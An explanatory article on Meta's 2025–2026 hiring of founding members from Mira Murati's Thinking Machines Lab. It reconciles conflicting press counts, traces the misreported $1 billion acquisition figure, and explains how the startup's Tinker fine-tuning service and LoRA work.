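# Meta's hiring of Thinking Machines Lab founding members in April 2026

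## What are Thinking Machines Lab and Meta Superintelligence Labs?

In April 2026, Business Insider reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had hired Joshua Gross, an engineer who had helped build the first product of Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco startup. Gross joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's AI models. Neither the startup nor the division was much more than a year old. Days later, Business Insider reported that Meta had also hired Mark Jen and Yinghai Lu, both members of the startup's founding team, and the researcher Tianyi Zhang. Meta had tried and failed to buy Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

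### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, Thinking Machines Lab's chief executive, became well known at OpenAI, which she joined in 2018 after working at Tesla and then at the hardware startup Leap Motion. She became OpenAI's chief technology officer in May 2022, and in that post led the work on ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. She ran the company for three days in November 2023 after its board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. She resigned in September 2024. *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup* (Goldman, 2025) summarises press reports that by October she was in talks to raise more than $100 million for a company she had not yet announced.

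The lab was announced on 18 February 2025 with 29 named staff. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, became chief scientist after five months at the rival lab Anthropic. Barret Zoph, a former vice president of research at OpenAI who had announced his departure soon after Murati's, became chief technology officer. Goldman wrote that "at least seven" of the 29 came from OpenAI. Weights & Biases' *Thinking Machines Lab*, a software vendor's blog post, gives the writer's own count of 21, and Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, puts the number at 20 out of roughly 30. The share was probably about two thirds. The others had worked at Google DeepMind, Character.AI, the French company Mistral and Meta, which had therefore lost staff to Murati before it began hiring from her lab.

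Thinking Machines Lab says on its website that its purpose is to make AI systems "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable". It sold nothing for most of its first year, then launched its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. Tinker is a paid service that developers use to adapt existing models to their own uses.

Thinking Machines Lab is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns. This form does not by itself give a founder special power. Murati's power came from the terms on which she took investors' money. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* that those terms gave her a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes plus one. On a board of five, she would have five votes to the other directors'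 four, enough to outvote them even if they all opposed her.

A second provision covered votes by shareholders, who must approve a sale in most companies. Fortune (2025) relayed a report in May 2025 that the founding team would hold shares with 100 times the votes of standard shares. If everyone else held standard shares, a founding team that owned 1% of the company would have slightly more than half the votes. Founders of fashionable startups often keep extra votes, but a commentator consulted by Fortune thought complete control of the board was "quite rare", because it leaves the other directors with no real say over decisions such as when to sell. The company declined to comment on the terms. If the reports are accurate, nobody could have bought Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 without Murati's agreement.

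Murati's startup received about $2 billion that summer from its seed round, the first round in which a startup sells new shares to investors. Seed rounds usually bring in a few million dollars at most, enough for a handful of people to find out whether their idea works. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) calls Murati's the largest in Silicon Valley's history. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and the other investors included the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD and the trading firm Jane Street. The government of Albania, where Murati was born, amended its 2025 budget to put in $10 million.

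A company's valuation is its total worth at the price per share that investors have just paid. Press reports give two figures for this round, and both are correct. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) gives the value before the investment, while the $12 billion that the company announced in July includes the $2 billion of new cash. The new investors therefore paid $2 billion for about a sixth of the company. Because a private company's shares have no open market, employees who held some could not readily sell them at that price.

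The company had no revenue or product when the round closed, according to DealStreetAsia's *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b*. Investors were presumably valuing the staff and what they might go on to build. By the end of 2025, Murati was discussing another round at a $50 billion valuation, a little over four times the July figure. She was still seeking that money in January 2026, The Decoder reported, when the company lost two of its cofounders in a single week.

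### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta has been doing AI research for much longer. It opened a laboratory, now known as FAIR, in 2013, and between 2023 and 2025 it released four generations of Llama, a family of large language models. These models learn from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. The Llama models were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and modify their trained parameters, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the parameters of their leading models private.

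Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) describes its reception as lukewarm and reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said publicly that the team had "fudged" some of the results. Meta also postponed a larger model, Behemoth, over doubts about what it could do. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took charge of fixing the problems and began recruiting researchers himself, some of them at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe.

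His largest purchase came in June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares and labels the data other companies use to train their models. The price valued Scale at about $29 billion. The shares carried no votes, so Meta gained no control over Scale, which remained a separate business. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to become Meta's first chief AI officer. Meta still owns the stake, so the $14.3 billion was not simply the price of hiring Wang. But the deal set a pattern relevant to what followed, in which Meta was willing to spend as much as an acquisition might cost to hire someone, while leaving the company that person had built outside Meta.

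Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs on 30 June 2025, with Wang as its head and Nat Friedman, former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub, in charge of products. "Superintelligence" means AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, which Meta hopes to build. Zuckerberg's memo to staff listed eleven new recruits. Two days earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that Meta had hired four OpenAI researchers, including Shengjia Zhao and Jiahui Yu. Daniel Gross, a cofounder of the startup Safe Superintelligence, also joined early. He is not the Joshua Gross involved in the April 2026 hiring.

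In August 2025 Meta divided the new organisation into four groups and dissolved the team that had been responsible for Llama. TBD Lab, which Wang leads directly, builds the large language models. FAIR continues with longer-term research. Friedman's group, Products and Applied Research, puts the models into Meta's apps, and an infrastructure group under Aparna Ramani runs the computing systems the other three depend on.

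In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and the infrastructure units, while offering extraordinary sums to recruit other AI staff. LeCun, its chief scientist, left in November after twelve years, when the company asked him to report to Wang. Meta already had plenty of staff but wanted particular skills. Meta Superintelligence Labs employed about 3,000 people in 2025, whereas Murati had started with 29. On 8 April 2026 the division released its first model, Muse Spark, which was closed, unlike Llama. About a week later, on 16 April, *Meta Hires Fifth Talent From Mira Murati’s Startup* (Ziyauddin, 2026) covered Joshua Gross's move.

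### Cofounders, founding members and employees

News stories about Thinking Machines Lab use "cofounder", "founding member" and "founding engineer" loosely, sometimes for the same person, so their totals vary. This makes it unclear exactly what was being counted in Ziyauddin's "fifth".

A cofounder is one of the few people a company formally names as having started it. By most accounts, Thinking Machines Lab has six. *Thinking Machines*, a profile by the investor Lightspeed, lists Murati, Schulman, Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. Contrary Research names the same six, and The Decoder also counts six. Tulloch's status is a little less clear. Kahn and Goldman write that Zoph and Metz were "officially" cofounders, but say only that Tulloch, who left for Meta in late 2025, "was considered" one.

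The founding team is a larger group, made up of the people the company listed under that heading on an early version of its website. Most were engineers and researchers who took a job at the very beginning, rather than founders in the legal or everyday sense, and their job titles could include the phrase. The Org's *Jacob Menick*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, describes Menick, who came from OpenAI in February 2025, as "Member Of Technical Staff, Founding Team". Many AI labs use "member of technical staff" for engineers and researchers of every rank, and "founding team" indicates that Menick joined at the start.

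In these counts, anyone who joined later is an ordinary employee, however senior. Soumith Chintala, a creator of PyTorch, the software much of the field uses to build its models, joined from Meta and was the startup's chief technology officer by April 2026, but he is neither a cofounder nor a founding member. Losing a chief technology officer would presumably hurt the startup more than losing a junior engineer from the original list, but only the engineer would count as a lost founding member.

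The cofounders are also members of the founding team. When Zoph, Metz and their colleague Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, Kahn and Goldman reported the loss of three founding team members, while The Decoder reported the loss of two cofounders. Both counts were correct, because Schoenholz was a member of the founding team but not a cofounder.

### Why a few people can matter so much

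Meta already had thousands of AI staff, but it pursued a startup's engineers one at a time, partly because of how large models are trained. Training one means running thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months to adjust billions of parameters. Before the run starts, a small group must decide which data to use and in what proportions, how to divide the model among the chips, and how much to adjust the parameters at each step. Trials on smaller models help, but they predict a large model's behaviour imperfectly, so the company may discover a poor choice only after using a great deal of computing time. Engineers who have been through several such runs have seen what goes wrong, and much of what they know has never been published.

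Thinking Machines Lab made the same point about the industry at its launch, complaining that knowledge of how to train these systems was "concentrated within the top research labs". The company had an interest in saying so, because it was offering to spread that knowledge and had just hired some of the people who had it. However, Kahn and Goldman observe that the Chinese startups DeepSeek and Moonshot AI built competitive models without recruiting from the same pool. Capable teams can evidently work out much of this themselves, which suggests that an experienced recruit mainly saves a company time and failed attempts.

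Departures also have a financial cost for a startup. Murati's investors had put $2 billion into a company with no product, largely because of its staff. Kahn and Goldman note that venture capitalists generally dislike it when founding team members leave.

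## Who moved to Meta in April 2026, and why do the counts differ?

Business Insider reported the moves in mid-April 2026, but Joshua Gross's LinkedIn profile lists March as the month he started at Meta. Later coverage gives no start dates for Mark Jen, Yinghai Lu or Tianyi Zhang, who may also have joined some weeks before the news broke.

Business Insider counted Gross as the fifth founding member of Thinking Machines Lab to go to Meta. Days later it added Jen and Lu, bringing the total to seven. Other outlets repeated these totals, though in one case the number meant something different. Together, the outlets name only six of the seven people.

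### The people Meta hired

Gross worked for Meta and OpenAI before joining Murati's startup as a founding member of the technical staff. Infinity Compliance, an Indian company-registration firm, reposted a news story, *Meta poaches another founding member from Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab*, that cites his LinkedIn profile for the March start and places him in Meta's engineering leadership. The Next Web says he leads engineering teams within Meta Superintelligence Labs. The descriptions are compatible, but neither explains which teams he leads or what they build.

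Jen and Lu had worked at Meta before, as had Andrew Tulloch, the cofounder who moved there in late 2025. TBPN Digest's *Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab with stacked OpenAI alumni team* (2025) mentions Tulloch's earlier work on machine-learning systems at Meta and OpenAI. Two more founding members, Christian Gibson and Noah Shpak, went to Meta in February 2026.

At least four of these six people were therefore returning to Meta, which probably made them easier to recruit. Meta could ask its own staff what they were like to work with, and the recruits already knew something about how the company worked. Their earlier jobs do not show who made the first approach, though, since an engineer who wants to leave a startup may well call a former manager.

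Zhang was not on the founding team and so does not count towards the seven. Zhang is also harder to identify, because the name is common. dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, has separate entries for at least 16 researchers called Tianyi Zhang. One of them was first author of BERTScore, a 2020 paper on grading machine-written text by how closely its meaning matches a reference text. Another, who runs *Tianyi "Tony" Zhang's Website*, received a doctorate from Rice University in August 2025 and works on compressing large models and making them cheaper to train and run.

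The reports do not establish which Tianyi Zhang Meta hired, so crediting the recruit with either person's research would be a guess. The Rice graduate is a plausible match, because someone who finished a doctorate in August 2025 could easily have joined the startup too late for its founding team, and a company that serves AI models to billions of people has an obvious use for cheaper ones. The same reasoning could also fit several of the others.

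### Five, then seven

Ziyauddin wrote that Gross was Meta's fifth such hire, but Infinity Compliance, also citing Business Insider, calls him the fifth founding member to leave the startup, whether for Meta or elsewhere.

The second version cannot be right, because six other members of the founding team had left by the end of February 2026. Tulloch, Gibson and Shpak had gone to Meta, and Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz had returned to OpenAI. Gross was therefore at least the seventh to leave, and "fifth" makes sense only as a count of people who went to Meta.

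The later total of seven fits this reading, since it equals the earlier five plus Jen and Lu. TechCrunch's *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain*, published in late April, cites Business Insider for the figure, so it is not an independent count. Business Insider presumably added the two names to its earlier total, so if the five wrongly included someone, the seven does too.

The table below rebuilds the count from the names that have come out.

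| Person | On the founding team? | Move to Meta | Place in Business Insider's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Yes, and a cofounder | Late 2025 | Among the first four |
| Christian Gibson | Yes | February 2026 | Among the first four |
| Noah Shpak | Yes | February 2026 | Among the first four |
| Name not given | Presumably | Before mid-April 2026 | Among the first four |
| Joshua Gross | Yes | Started in March 2026, reported in mid-April | Fifth |
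| Mark Jen | Yes | Reported in April 2026, days after Gross | Sixth or seventh |
| Yinghai Lu | Yes | Reported with Jen | Sixth or seventh |
| Tianyi Zhang | No | Reported with Jen and Lu | Not counted |

The gap in the fourth row has several possible explanations. Business Insider may have named the person in an earlier story that other outlets did not pick up, known of a move that it chose not to publish, or counted someone whose place on the founding team is debatable. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz joined Meta only in August 2026, after several months at OpenAI, so he does not account for the gap.

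One other person is known to have made the same move. Princeton computer scientist Danqi Chen keeps a public list of where former members of the research group now work. It includes Yong Lin, a postdoctoral researcher in 2024–2025 who went first to Thinking Machines Lab and is now at Meta's TBD Lab. Chen gives no dates for either job and does not mention the founding team. Lin's fellowship could have ended in time for the startup's launch in February 2025, but it more likely ended later, which would mean Lin was not a founding member.

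Lin is therefore a weak candidate for the empty row, but the entry shows that Business Insider's count of seven does not include everyone who went from the startup to Meta. With Zhang, the total is at least eight, or at least nine if Lin is not the missing founding member. There may be others, since the press has more reason to write about a founding member than about someone who joined six months later.

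The Next Web still gave the number as five on 21 April. TechCrunch's article dates Business Insider's second story to the previous week, within a few days of The Next Web's, so the lower figure was already out of date or soon would be. The Next Web names only two of the five, Tulloch and Gross, and describes theirs as the departures with the best-documented destinations and roles.

The Next Web's wider claim, that Murati had lost most of the team she built the company around, is weaker. It adds three departures to OpenAI and one to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but its total is still only nine people, less than a third of the 29 named at the launch.

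Some of the dates are also unreliable. Infinity Compliance puts Tulloch's move in August 2025, while The Next Web gives October, which better fits other reports that he moved late in the year.

These totals count arrivals, so they do not show how many of the group still work at Meta. Tulloch is counted among the seven, although *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in September that the cofounder was leaving.

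### How such moves become known

Companies rarely announce individual engineering hires, and startups have even less reason to announce departures. Reporters learn of these moves from other evidence, which varies in quality.

People write their own LinkedIn profiles, but a profile is good evidence that someone has taken a job, because colleagues would soon notice a false entry. It is less useful for dates. It shows the month a job began, but people update their profiles when they choose, and some never do. Gross started at Meta between two and six weeks before the first reports of his move. A count based on profiles can easily miss people who left quietly, and people do not usually list their pay or their reasons for moving.

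TechCrunch looked at many Thinking Machines Lab employees' profiles and, according to 4o4 AI's summary, found that the startup had hired more people from Meta than from any other employer. That is partly to be expected, because Meta employs so many AI engineers, but it means that stories about Meta's hiring describe only one direction of the movement between the two companies.

LinkedIn profiles don't reliably show who belonged to the founding team, because people choose their own job titles. The list on the startup's early website is better evidence, but the company can change it, so reporters depend on archived copies. Someone who joined a month after the launch might be missing from the first version and present in the next, so two reporters using copies from different dates could reach different totals without either making a mistake. If a name disappears from the page, the person has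 probably left, but the page won't show where they went.

The news coverage of the launch does not fill the gap. Goldman named eight of the staff, mostly the better-known people from OpenAI. TBPN Digest named a few others, misspelling Zoph as "Zoff" and Tulloch as "Tullock". Neither mentioned Gross, Jen, Lu, Gibson or Shpak. The five were experienced engineers but not public figures, which helps explain why so little has come out about their moves.

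Unnamed sources can provide details that public records leave out, such as the size of an offer or the reason for a quarrel, but readers cannot judge how much the source knows or stands to gain. This matters less for a change of employer, because it soon becomes clear whether the person has joined the new company. Fried relied on one unnamed source for Metz's move to Meta, which is reasonable support for that claim but would be weak support for a claim about Metz's pay.

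An announcement by the new employer is stronger evidence. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced on X that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz were returning to the company. Fortune (2026) reports that she also explained who would report to whom. Her announcement leaves little doubt about where the three went or what their positions were, although it gave OpenAI's side of the story.

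### What the companies and the recruits said

A Thinking Machines Lab spokesperson confirmed Tulloch's departure, telling the Wall Street Journal that "Andrew has decided to pursue a different path for personal reasons". Reuters relayed the Journal's story but could not immediately verify it or reach the startup, and Meta did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. "Personal reasons" is a standard phrase for departures of every kind, so it reveals very little about why he left.

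There is less evidence for the April moves. Neither Infinity Compliance nor The Next Web quotes Gross, Meta or the startup about his move. Business Insider may well have asked them all for comment, as reporters normally do, and outlets that rewrite a story often leave out that a company declined to comment. The closest thing to a first-hand statement in this coverage is Gross's LinkedIn profile, which gives his new employer and the month he started, but no reason for leaving the startup.

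## Did Meta turn to hiring because it could not buy the company?

Mark Zuckerberg approached Murati about buying Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and went after her staff that summer, but nobody has shown that the April 2026 hires were part of the same effort. Several outlets connect them, saying that Zuckerberg offered about $1 billion for the company, Murati refused, and Meta set about hiring her founding team instead. The Next Web writes that Meta "pivoted to recruiting the founding team one by one". The $1 billion price is probably a mistake.

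### The attempt to buy

The Verge's *Meta held talks to buy Thinking Machines, Perplexity, and Safe Superintelligence* was the first account of the talks. It reported that Zuckerberg had recently discussed buying Murati's startup, the AI search company Perplexity, and Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever had helped start in 2024. Reuters' *BRIEF-Meta Held Talks To Buy Thinking Machines, Perplexity, And Safe Superintelligence* (2025) dates the story to 20 June 2025. Unnamed sources told The Verge that none of the talks had reached a formal offer, partly because of disagreements over price and strategy. This explanation covers all three companies together, so price may not have been a factor in the talks with Murati.

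Six weeks later, on 1 August, the Wall Street Journal published a blunter account, *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025), which said that Zuckerberg had contacted Murati "a few months ago" and offered to buy her company, and that she said no. TechCrunch's *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain*, published in late April 2026, puts the talks at around the same time the year before, which would mean spring 2025.

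The Journal reports an offer and The Verge does not, but they may be describing the same conversation. If Meta's chief executive told Murati that he wanted to buy her company, and she said it was not for sale before any price was put in writing, the Journal could fairly call that an offer and The Verge's sources could fairly say that the talks never reached the formal stage. It is harder to tell whether Murati refused or the two sides failed to agree.

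Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Journal that the company was not interested in acquiring Thinking Machines Lab. He was describing Meta's position at the start of August, so his statement does not contradict an approach months earlier.

Infinity Compliance's *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*, a repost of a New York Times story from January 2026, reports that Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz had urged Murati to sell the company or at least make some kind of deal. Meta had discussed a purchase, and Murati had grown closer to the chief executive of Anthropic, but no deal followed. Murati controlled the board, so she could turn Meta down whatever the other three thought. But people who would have welcomed a sale to Meta had less reason to turn away its recruiters.

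### Where the $1 billion price came from

Jin and Hagey's article contains no purchase price. The $1 billion in its headline is the pay package Zuckerberg offered Andrew Tulloch, the cofounder he most wanted to hire.

Other outlets soon presented the $1 billion figure as an offer for the company. By 6 August, Bizz Buzz's *Mira Murati Rejected $1 Billion from Meta* (2025) described a $1 billion acquisition offer. Oneindia's *Mark Zuckerberg’s $1.5 Billion Offer Rejected by Mira Murati’s AI Cofounder* wrongly credits the Journal with reporting that Zuckerberg had offered to buy the startup for $1 billion. The mistake is easiest to see in TelecomLive's *Angry at Mira Murati for refusing Meta’s $1 Billion Job Offer*. The headline keeps the Journal's phrase "job offer" but has Murati refusing it, and the text says she declined to sell her company "despite a $1 billion offer". Someone apparently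 thought the Journal's headline described Murati's answer to Zuckerberg.

The Next Web was still using the $1 billion figure in April 2026, with "reportedly" and no source. A reporter may have independently learned of a real bid of that size, but Oneindia and TelecomLive both rely on the Journal, so their stories add no evidence for one.

The price is also implausibly low. The July 2025 funding round valued the startup at $12 billion, twelve times as much. Zuckerberg probably made his approach before that round closed, so the July valuation is an imperfect comparison. But the press had already reported in April 2025 that Murati was looking for $2 billion. She would have had little reason to consider half that for the whole company, and Zuckerberg could have known this from the reports.

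Meta was considering much larger purchases at the time. It invested in Scale AI at a valuation of about $29 billion, and investors had valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in March 2025, according to Spyglass' newsletter commentary *No Deal is Safe as Meta Furiously Goes After Superintelligence*. An offer to Murati of several billion dollars would fit these figures better than an offer of $1 billion. By September 2026, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*, she was negotiating a new round of $1 billion or more at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money. At those minimum figures, $1 billion would buy about 2.4% of the company.

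The Next Web concludes from the lower price that Meta was willing to spend more on hiring the startup's people individually than it had offered for the whole company. Nobody can make that comparison without a reliable figure for the offer.

### The approaches to staff

Jin and Hagey report that in the weeks after Murati's refusal, Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees. Contrary Research dates these approaches to August 2025, when the Journal described them, but they happened earlier, probably in June and July. Wired had reported some of them before the Journal did.

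Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang both messaged Tulloch repeatedly. Tulloch turned down a package that the Journal said could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion, and none of his colleagues left either. Stone disputed the terms, calling the Journal's description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous" and saying that any such package's value depended on Meta's share price rising. Jin and Hagey do not report any denial that Meta had contacted the startup's staff.

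The Information later confirmed that every researcher at the startup who received an offer that summer declined it. Murati shared a flattering news report about the failed recruiting effort with her staff on Slack, but warned them not to gloat, because the publicity was a distraction and they had not yet built a product.

Jin and Hagey attribute such refusals partly to loyalty. Many of the colleagues who followed Murati from OpenAI came from the team that taught ChatGPT to converse. The OpenAI researchers who rejected Meta that summer also had other reasons, including reluctance to see their work used in a product that depends on advertising, and Murati's staff may have felt the same.

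Tulloch's refusal lasted about ten weeks. *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Andrew Tulloch heads to Meta* (Ha, 2025) says that he announced his departure in a message to colleagues on Friday, 10 October 2025. The Journal reported it the next day. The startup had announced Tinker, its first product, nine days before his message. Tulloch may have waited for that launch, though the timing could also be a coincidence.

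The startup said Tulloch was leaving for personal reasons. The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch* repeats that explanation and adds that Meta had first approached him after failing to buy the company. Both the approach and personal reasons could have contributed to his decision. It is not clear whether Meta made a new offer in the autumn or Tulloch contacted Meta himself.

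When he left Murati's startup, he was returning to the company where he had spent much of his career. He had worked on machine learning at Facebook for 18 months before going to Cambridge as a graduate student. He then joined Facebook's AI research group in California, where he rose to distinguished engineer, one of the company's highest technical ranks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, tried to hire him in 2016, but he didn't move there until seven years later.

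### Was it a planned raid?

In one sense, Meta's failure to buy the startup led to the hiring, since it would not have needed to recruit Murati's engineers if it already employed them. Calling the hires a planned raid also implies that Meta singled out the company after being refused, and that the 2026 hires resulted from the same plan.

There is good evidence that Meta paid the startup special attention in the summer of 2025. Over a few weeks, Zuckerberg himself contacted more than a dozen of its 50 employees, at least a quarter of the company. Meta also approached more than 100 people at OpenAI and had hired at least ten of them by August, but OpenAI had thousands of employees. The difference in proportions somewhat exaggerates Meta's focus on the startup, because Murati's staff were mostly researchers and engineers, the people Meta wanted, while OpenAI also employed many people in sales,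 law and other work irrelevant to a new AI lab.

Something similar had happened at Safe Superintelligence, where Sutskever rejected Zuckerberg's offer to buy the company and Meta then hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. Spyglass took this as a sign of how ruthless Zuckerberg was. Meta thus twice pursued a startup's leaders after a refusal, perhaps in response to it. Jin and Hagey report that Safe Superintelligence discouraged employees from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles, partly to keep recruiters away, while Thinking Machines Lab had published a list of its founding team.

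The claim about motive is less well supported. Jin and Hagey write that Zuckerberg "responded by launching a full-scale raid", but they don't attribute the phrase or the causal link to anyone. Their sources may well have told them that he was reacting to the refusal, or the reporters may have inferred it from the order of events. The Next Web says multiple outlets have described Meta's strategy as a "full-scale raid", but Oneindia and TelecomLive took those words from the Journal.

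Meta was also hiring widely at the time. Eight days after The Verge described the purchase talks, Fortune reported that Meta had recruited four people from OpenAI. Google and Apple also lost researchers to Meta that summer. Zuckerberg was therefore trying to buy companies and hire individuals in the same weeks, so "pivoted" is a poor description. Even if he had never tried to buy Thinking Machines Lab, he would probably still have written to some of its researchers.

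The recruits' past employment at Meta also offers an ordinary explanation for their hiring. Jin and Hagey name two people whom Meta had hired from Anthropic by August 2025, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, and both had previously spent several years at Meta. At least four of the six identified founding members who left Murati's startup for Meta had also worked there before. Meta seems to have had the most success recruiting former employees, wherever they were working. This does not rule out a campaign, because it would make sense to start one with people who already knew the company.

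The reports of April 2026 came six months after Tulloch's move, but Meta had hired others in between. Christian Gibson and Noah Shpak joined in February and Joshua Gross in March. Zoph had also talked to leaders of Meta Superintelligence Labs before leaving in January, according to a source in a Wired report excerpted in Briefly's *Thinking Machines Cofounder's Office Relationship Preceded His Termination*. According to Contrary Research, Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had discussed moving together to either Meta or OpenAI.

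These talks show that Meta was still a possible destination for Murati's senior staff months after the summer approaches, but not that Meta started the talks. Zoph, by his own account, contacted Sam Altman about returning to OpenAI as early as October, so he may well have contacted Meta too. OpenAI hired all three. Fried treats Metz's later move to Meta as part of a wider pattern of leading researchers moving between rival labs.

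The trouble at the startup in January probably prompted some of the later hires, though Meta's earlier approaches may have made them easier. The New York Times reported that, besides the three who left together, about nine of the company's roughly 100 employees had gone to OpenAI or had offers from it. After the chief technology officer and several colleagues left in the same week, the remaining employees had good reason to think about their own future, and Meta, which had courted them the previous summer, would have been an obvious company to call. Meta was not the only company to benefit, since Devendra Chaplot went to xAI in March.

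Meta was also recruiting elsewhere in the spring of 2026. Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026), published on 11 April, reported that Meta was hiring Peter Hoeschele, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan, who had helped run OpenAI's data-centre project. Kenneth Li, a researcher who had spent ten months at Meta, went the other way and joined Thinking Machines Lab in April.

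Meta's approaches in summer 2025 were a deliberate campaign, directed by Zuckerberg himself, and at first they failed completely. There is much less evidence of a campaign behind the 2026 hires. What is known about Gibson, Shpak, Gross, Mark Jen and Yinghai Lu is mostly their employers and approximate dates. Without knowing who made first contact in each case, it is impossible to say whether Meta was still working through the previous year's list or hiring people who had decided to leave anyway.

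## What is Tinker, and what did these engineers know how to build?

Tinker is an online service for training existing language models. A customer writes a short program on an ordinary computer, and the program sends instructions to Thinking Machines Lab's machines, which do the training. The Next Web reports that Joshua Gross, the first of the April recruits to make the news, built Tinker before joining Meta. Tinker is the best public evidence of what the startup's engineers could do, because the company has published a manual for it, tutorials and a study of the method it uses.

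Fine-tuning a large model usually takes many GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* attributes most of the "engineering pain" to splitting the work between chips, fitting it into their memory and recovering from failures. Some companies spare customers this work by taking their data and returning a trained model. The newsletter article *Fine-Tuning Simplified* points out that Tinker's customers, by contrast, keep control of the training algorithm, which matters to researchers who want to change it.

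### Training a model with four calls

A customer's program controls Tinker by sending it requests, or calls. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the front page of the manual, lists the main ones:

- `forward_backward` runs the customer's data through the model, measures the error, and works out how a small change to each trainable parameter would affect it. These results are the gradients.
- `optim_step` uses the gradients to adjust the parameters.
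- `sample` makes the model write something.
- `save_state` stores the training run so that it can continue later.

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies good answers and trains the model to make them more likely. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 102* trains Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, on eight short conversations about Tinker. The customer's program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and marks those in the answers. It calls `forward_backward`, and Tinker returns the probability that the model gave to each correct token. The program then calls `optim_step`, which completes one training step.

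The tutorial repeats this step 15 times on the same eight conversations, with most steps taking around two seconds. At the first step the error was 2.43, meaning the model gave the correct token about a 9% probability on average. By the last step the error had fallen to 0.0009, and the probability had risen to about 99.9%. The program then called `sample` to test the result. The model had memorised the eight answers, and it answered "What is Tinker?" almost word for word as in its training data, but it had not learned the software. When asked how to save a checkpoint, which none of the eight conversations covered, it wrote code that bears no resemblance to `save_state`.

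Tinker uses a common training method called Adam, which keeps a running average of each parameter's recent gradients and another of their squares, and uses both to decide how much to change the parameter next. The developer's blog post *Tinker* (2026) explains that `save_state` stores these averages along with the parameters, so training can resume exactly where it stopped. A separate call saves only the parameters, which is enough to use the model.

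In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so the customer doesn't have to supply any. A program grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 04*, the model is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the task is school mathematics. At each step, the customer's program calls `sample` for eight answers to each of 16 problems. An answer scores 1 if its final number is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then subtracts the average score for that problem. If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers get 0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. The program sends the answers and adjusted scores through `forward_backward`, and `optim_step` makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

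If all eight answers are wrong or all are right, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happened with at least half the problems at every step of the tutorial's published run. The run shows how the procedure works, but the average score barely improved, from 0.070 at the first step to 0.078 at the tenth.

### How LoRA lets customers share a model

Tinker does not change a model's original parameters. It uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which researchers introduced in 2021 and which trains a small add-on instead. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA replaces each matrix $W$ with

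$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner matrices, $r$ is their width, known as the rank, and $\alpha$ is a fixed number that sets how strongly the add-on counts. Training adjusts only $B$ and $A$. Since $B$ starts out filled with zeros, the add-on has no effect at first.

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 32, the default in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and $A$ has 32 rows and 4,096 columns. Each has 131,072 parameters, so the add-on has 262,144, or 1.6% as many as $W$. Multiplying $B$ by $A$ gives a matrix the same size as $W$, so the add-on can change every entry of $W$, but only in combinations of 32 basic patterns.

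This saving lets many customers share one model. If 100 customers each fine-tuned all of Llama-3.1-8B, the company would need 100 copies. With LoRA, they can all use the same unchanged copy. A rank-32 add-on for this model has about 88 million parameters, roughly 1.1% of the total, so all 100 add-ons take up little more space than one extra copy. LoRA saves even more memory during training, because the gradients and Adam's running averages also need memory for every parameter being trained. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it.

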